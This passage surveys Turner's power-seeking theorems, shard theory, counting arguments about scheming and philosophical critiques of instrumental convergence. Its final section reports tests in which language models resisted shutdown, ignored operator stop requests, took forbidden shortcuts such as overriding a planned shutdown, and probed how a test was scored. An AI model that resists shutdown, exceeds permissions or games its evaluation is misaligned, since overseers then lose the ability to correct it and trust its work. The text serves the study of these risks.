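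Another commenter disputed that alignment researchers had simply misunderstood the algorithms. Students had been learning since at least 2016 that policy-gradient methods strengthen whatever behavior earned reward. Researchers studied optimal agents partly because they are easier to reason about, and partly because the most impressive systems of the time, such as AlphaGo, did search for actions that scored well on a learned objective. The commenter also warned against the opposite mistake of concluding that an algorithm that only adjusts probabilities can never produce an agent that plans and optimizes.

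### From reinforcement to shards

In September 2022, Turner and Pope proposed that training builds "shards", which would explain what it produces if it doesn't usually produce a desire for reward. They started from the question of how people come to have their values. A shard is a set of learned computations that pushes decisions in a particular direction when certain circumstances activate it. Past reinforcement in similar circumstances built it up.

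The cleaning robot might form a shard as follows. At first it grabs some trash by accident, and the reward makes it more likely to grab trash in front of it. Later it turns towards trash at the edge of its view, grabs it and gets another reward, so turning becomes more likely too. Eventually it learns to visit rooms where it has found trash before. The habits and plans that together get trash into the bin make up a trash shard. Other rewards might build a shard for recharging, and when both are active the robot's behaviour depends on their relative strength. New learning also tends to build on old concepts. In Turner's example, someone who already runs from wolves and then gets a fright from a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals in general.

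This is why the programme studied learned values instead of optimal policies. An optimal policy depends only on the environment, the reward function and the discount rate, so two robots with the same task and the same reward have the same optimal policies. But if one learned in tidy offices and the other in crowded kitchens, they may have learned to care about different things. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that alignment researchers should stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize and ask how training can develop good thinking in an agent. Team Shard, a group of researchers that includes many trainees from the MATS programme for new alignment researchers, has worked on such questions with Turner.

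### How Turner revised the power-seeking papers

The change shows first in the wording of the sequel. Turner's dissertation of May 2022 contains an early version as a chapter, and Turner and Tadepalli published the final version later that year:

| Dissertation, May 2022 | Published paper, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Future agents may "capably optimize their formal objective functions" | Future agents may "capably optimize goals in the world" |
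| A useful algorithm trains an agent to optimize "its specified formal objective" | A useful algorithm trains an agent "to accomplish some task" |
| Better methods "will (eventually) train" capable power-seeking agents | Better methods "may (eventually) train" them |
| Policies will tend to seek power insofar as they optimize their training reward | Policies will tend to seek power if different rewards train different internal goals |

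The published paper labels that last idea speculation and compares it to changing a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change the person's priorities. A new footnote cites Turner's essay and says that the paper uses "reward function" loosely. The revision was incomplete, because the conclusion still says that, with sufficiently advanced training, "the trained agents will tend to seek power over the world".

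Turner had already considered the gap between reward and learned goals in his dissertation's introduction, where he imagines agents that learn goals that merely correlated with reward during training. But he mostly leaves this gap out of the chapters with the theorems.

Turner waited until February 2023 to post an introduction to Turner and Tadepalli's paper on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research. He said that he was more excited about shard theory and had feared that sharing the result would reinforce mistaken worries about "utility maximization". He thought the 2021 paper made the mistake about reward "super strongly" and the sequel less strongly.

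In May 2023 Turner put stronger warnings on his older blog posts. He described *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a 2019 post, as "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of reward functions and would probably harm readers' intuitions unless they had already absorbed his 2022 essay. He also added disclaimers to the 2021 paper. When other researchers extended that paper's formalism and kept its use of "reward functions" to mean goals, he objected to the term and said its use was largely his own fault.

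### Counting arguments and overfitting

Turner made his strongest criticism in March 2024, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, an essay that began as a retreat memo. He traced part of the field's confusion to Bostrom's claim in *Superintelligence* (2014) that reinforcement learning typically creates systems that seek to maximize a reward signal. Because of that idea, Turner wrote, "I personally misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems." In a footnote he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and named both papers as examples.

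The essay mainly criticized a different counting argument, about scheming, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had set out in a report. A scheming AI behaves well in training only to protect a hidden goal that it means to pursue later. According to the argument, an AI that gets high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still behave well. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore get high reward, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

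Turner quoted a reply by Pope and the researcher Nora Belrose, who showed that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction. Suppose a network is trained to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999 from a small set of examples. There are 100 million possible addition problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function that gets every training example right can give any answer to the other problems, and almost all such functions get nearly all of those problems wrong. By the counting argument, training should produce a network that has memorized its examples and can't add, but in practice, networks trained on this task learn to solve problems they haven't seen.

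The counting argument fails because training doesn't pick at random from the functions that fit the data. Many settings of a network's weights can produce the same function, and the network's design and the training algorithm make some functions much easier to reach than others. Turner thought that a sound version of the argument would have to estimate how much of the space of weights leads to scheming, and that nobody knew how to do this. He concluded that the counting argument gives almost no evidence for scheming, which is a weaker claim than saying scheming is unlikely.

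Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who had used counting arguments himself, responded online. By Turner's account, Hubinger agreed that counting functions is invalid but said that his own arguments had always counted settings of the weights or relied on the Solomonoff prior, a mathematical rule that gives shorter programs more probability. Turner replied that Hubinger had also admitted that nobody understood the space of weights well enough to make such arguments effectively. He considered the Solomonoff prior even less relevant, since it has nothing to do with neural networks.

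The overfitting example undermines the inference from "most parameter settings lead to power-seeking" to "training will probably lead to power-seeking". Turner made this inference in his dissertation when he said that an agent would very probably resist correction. The example doesn't refute his theorems, which concern what happens when someone changes a reward function or another parameter.

The essay is also narrower than its title suggests. Turner was arguing against the idea that ordinary pretraining and light training on human feedback would turn a language model into a schemer. He still worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects, about misuse by states, and about competitive pressure to automate decisions. A commenter asked about training an AI on the outcomes of its actions for a very long time, until it learned to pursue outcomes in general. Turner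 agreed that this "could be a very bad idea", though he did not think it would clearly lead to disaster. That setup is close to the one the power-seeking papers were about.

### What Turner kept

Turner never withdrew the mathematics. He said on his website that he was still proud of the 2021 paper and thought it well written within its scope. He considered the sequel more useful because it "actually has a shot of being applicable to realistic agents and training processes". That judgement remained on the website even after he called both papers irrelevant in his March 2024 essay.

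He still thought the theorems applied to a narrower class of agents. In his later note to Ngo, he wrote that they have interesting implications for agents with an internal utility function, meaning agents that predict the results of their plans and score them by their own standard. In 2023 he described the sequel as informative about decision-makers that "care about things", such as how many diamonds a decision leads to. If training produces an agent like that, the shuffling argument applies to the agent's own standard. The theorems do not establish whether training produces such agents or which standards they tend to learn.

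Turner also lowered his estimate of the danger, which was about 70% in his dissertation. In September 2024 he wrote that he was no longer so gloomy about technical alignment, and that most of the risk he still saw came from misuse.

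## Where critics and defenders of the theorems disagree

### Which goals to count

The theorems count every shuffling of a reward function (its orbit) equally, which Turner himself called unrealistic while he was still extending them. Designers reward observable things, such as eating dots in Pac-Man or scoring a touchdown. Shuffling the rewards among Pac-Man's states nearly always gives one screen a high reward and an almost identical screen none, with no simple rule behind the difference. Nobody would write such a reward function, so it is odd to count it.

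To fix this, Turner shuffled the weights on a few features of each state, as in the Montezuma's Revenge example. In another example, an agent in a small grid can reach a triangle if it goes left, and either a circle or a star if it goes right. Each shape has one weight, and whatever the three values are, at least two thirds of the ways to shuffle them make going right optimal. The original theorem, applied to the individual squares, guaranteed only half. In this grid, the tendency for the side with more options to be optimal is stronger under the more realistic goals.

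The repair doesn't always work. In another grid, the features are the agent's coordinates, and the left path ends at (−1, −1) and the right path at (1, 1). If both weights are negative, the agent goes left even after the weights are swapped. Turner applied the same reasoning to the strategy game StarCraft II, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the resources the agent holds at the end. If even one resource has a positive weight, a well-trained agent gathers it, and staying alive helps it do so. If every weight is negative, the agent throws its resources away and has no reason to avoid losing.

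The theorems still hold when only plausible goals are counted if, for every plausible goal that favours fewer options, the necessary swaps produce other plausible goals. This answers the complaint about gibberish goals, but someone still has to show which weights are plausible. The theorems also assume that the reward function is the agent's goal, which Turner later called a misconception.

The kind of thing a goal is about matters even more. Turner found a moderate tendency towards power for goals about states and a strong one for goals about everything the agent observes over time. The tendency disappears if goals can also depend in any way on the agent's own actions, as the goal of never having disobeyed an instruction does. In a deterministic environment, every record of actions in which the agent survives then has a counterpart in which it dies, and swapping their values turns a goal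 that favours survival into one that favours death.

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that counting shuffled goals reveals much about how an agent will behave. Thorstad imagines someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have been one. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 creates many more swaps that favour a crime, yet hardly changes the chance that the person will commit one. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad argued that because the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, they show at most that designers need to use some judgement. The claim that good reward functions are hard to find would need a separate argument.

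The best defence of treating every reshuffling of values among outcomes as equally likely is that it reflects ignorance of an agent's goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that if we know nothing about those goals, we have no reason to expect the agent to value one outcome above another. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. The argument hardly conflicts with Thorstad's here, because Thorstad thinks we know a good deal about how training shapes values, and Tarsney works out what to expect if we don't.

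The count also depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough to contain a copy of the agent's other options, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. Thorstad argues that if a sophisticated agent would instead see that all of Dreamland is much the same and value it like a single shutdown state, then the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour.

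The second answer seems right, but Turner's use of features preserves more of the counting argument than Thorstad allows. If a goal depends only on features that all Dreamland states share, Dreamland counts once, however large it is. The world outside still counts many times if its states differ in ways that matter to the goal. The argument then survives the Dreamland objection, but it requires knowing which features an agent cares about.

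### How much power an agent would want

Thorstad separates three claims that people call instrumental convergence. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as money or survival, would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents will probably pursue them. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that agents will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs this last claim. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare matter too.

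The shutdown results help explain why people can't stop a system that is already trying to disempower humanity, since it would resist shutdown, but not why it started trying. POWER doesn't explain this either, because an agent with high POWER is only well placed to achieve its goals, which might be to save the whales. Turner and colleagues' speculation about resources would come closer to supporting the argument, but they didn't prove it. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

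In his 2024 paper, Thorstad adds that the models describe a "wise fool", an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too crude to respond to reasons against doing so. In the 2026 paper, he asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that a model can recognise such reasons, but weaker evidence that it would act on them. The 2024 paper itself distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation.

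Tarsney agrees that there was no satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent goal, and tries to isolate what is right in the idea. In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. At each point it can bring about a certain set of lotteries, each of which gives every outcome a probability. More power means a larger set of lotteries. Convergence is weak if an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose more power as less, strict if it is more likely to, and absolute if it is certain to. The strength of the result depends on what "larger" means:

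| A position gives more power than another if it | Convergence |
|---|---|
| allows every lottery the other does, and more | strict |
| extends the other's lotteries in every direction | absolute |
| allows a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | weak |
| extends a relabelled copy in every direction | strict |

Survival usually meets the first condition. A living agent can do nothing, with roughly the same result as if it had died, or it can do something else. Free information never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can ignore it. The third condition is close to the copies of options in Turner's theorems.

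Most real choices open some options and close others, which makes it hard to rank positions by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 prefers the first position, where it expects 1 rather than 11/12. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers the second, where it expects 1/4 rather than 1/9. Tarsney uses this kind of case to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict, without more information about goals, which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Turner's POWER assigns a number to every state only because it starts from a particular distribution of goals.

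This difficulty largely disappears if an agent can get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, and most are worse, so an agent with little influence might accept large sacrifices or risks to get such power. Tarsney concludes that convergence is more predictive if future AI systems have a good chance of near-absolute power, but may have little predictive value if they have many rivals, because seeking power is then risky and rules out other things they want.

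In this framework, Thorstad's reluctance to rob a bank is either a downside of getting power or a dislike of the act itself. Tarsney suggests that an agent we know nothing about is no more likely to be averse to seeking power than attracted to it, so agents might still tend to seek power overall. Turner's result about actions shows that this tendency disappears if goals can depend on actions without restriction.

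In Tarsney's sense, one agent can also gain power without reducing anyone else's. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept whatever any of the others suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict becomes likely when agents want different things and won't defer, but Tarsney leaves open when seeking power means disempowering others. The defence therefore supports Goal Pursuit in some situations but doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and Tarsney doesn't claim that it does.

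### From reward functions to trained systems

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to connect the theorems to training. They accepted that an agent may not learn to pursue its training reward, and assumed instead that it learns some goal that fits its behaviour in training. For example, in the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

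Suppose a trained agent is in a new situation, can't return to any state it saw in training, and must choose between shutting down and carrying on. Training didn't constrain the rewards of these new states, so shuffling them gives another goal that fits training equally well. We can therefore still swap shutdown's reward with that of a state the agent can keep returning to, as before. If there are n such states and γ is high enough, at least n out of every n + 1 goals that fit training favour avoiding shutdown (at least nine in ten if n is 9).

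Krakovna and Kramar's conclusion that the agent will probably avoid shutdown also depends on the assumption that training picks at random among the goals that fit. They list this among the simplifying assumptions they hope later work will relax. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds the assumption implausible because someone who has learned not to steal goats won't steal an unattended albino snake just because albino snakes never came up, and language models also apply what they have learned to new cases. The overfitting example counts against the assumption too.

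The objection seems right about the random choice of goals, but a goal can still fit training perfectly and lead to unintended behaviour in a new setting, as CoinRun illustrates. The theorem can't show how often this will happen.

Thorstad also argues, in discussing a different theorem, that a request to shut down changes what an agent has reason to do. A dog may want to eat something foul off the pavement and still prefer to drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent with some regard for people could take an urgent request as evidence that carrying on would end badly. The theorems of Turner and of Krakovna and Kramar include a shutdown state, but they don't model anyone asking the agent to enter it.

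Turner's scepticism about counting has limits. A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* asked about very long training on outcomes, noting that many people who worry about deceptive AI expect such training to be the best way to build powerful, general systems. Turner replied, "You train for agency, you might well get agency", and said that the agency might be broad in scope. He considered this training more dangerous than pretraining a language model. His reply makes Krakovna and Kramar's first assumption, that the agent learns a goal, more plausible for this kind of training, but it doesn't support their assumption that the goal is random.

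### Tests on language models

Researchers have since tested what language models do when shutdown or a rule gets in the way of a task. As Thorstad recounts, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that they were about to be shut down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to accept shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%.

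Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives a less alarming explanation. The company's interpretability team analysed Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same environment and concluded that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance vanished when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. Avoiding shutdown because it would interrupt a task is still a narrow kind of instrumental reasoning, but it is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation in every task.

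Thorstad objected to drawing broad conclusions from a single study of a single task. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested far more situations. It inserted six kinds of shutdown request at ten points in each of 150 coding tasks and recorded work sessions, and ran these on seven models, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check whether a request came from a trusted operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in the recorded sessions of real developers' work. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on the second benchmark, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% throughout.

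The models' stated reasons included doubt that the request was genuine, putting the task first, and being nearly finished. Many responses gave no reason. One model, warned that it had used 95% of its budget and told to stop, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Doubt doesn't explain every case, since about 61% of the failures to comply in the developer sessions came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine.

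When the models had no way to check requests, Qwen's rate on the second benchmark rose to 47.5% and Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%. Some of this caution may be useful, however. When the researchers planted fake shutdown requests in the data that models read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Fable 5 stopped in one. Biyani and colleagues also note that they tested only goals given in the prompt. Their method can't test whether an agent would resist shutdown to pursue a goal it acquired in training, or whether it would try to stop people from requesting shutdown.

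In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) examined what makes such behaviour more likely. They gave ten models seven computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or overriding a planned shutdown. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), including some in which the rules allowed it. Two Gemini models took it in 57 of those 86 runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did.

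When the researchers blocked the official route, the number of runs with a shortcut rose from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it didn't help with the task. This comparison supports the basic idea behind instrumental convergence, because models responded to the shortcut's usefulness even when permission stayed the same. But each model was pursuing an assigned task, so it doesn't show that agents with very different goals would all seek power. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

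In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that AI agents involved in a security incident seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored. They might have valued the score for its own sake, which would count against Turner's prediction that trained agents probably won't care mainly about reward. Or they might have wanted to complete their task and needed to know what counted as success. Under either explanation, the agents sought information because it was useful for a particular end, so the incident doesn't show that they wanted power for its own sake or for goals beyond the test.
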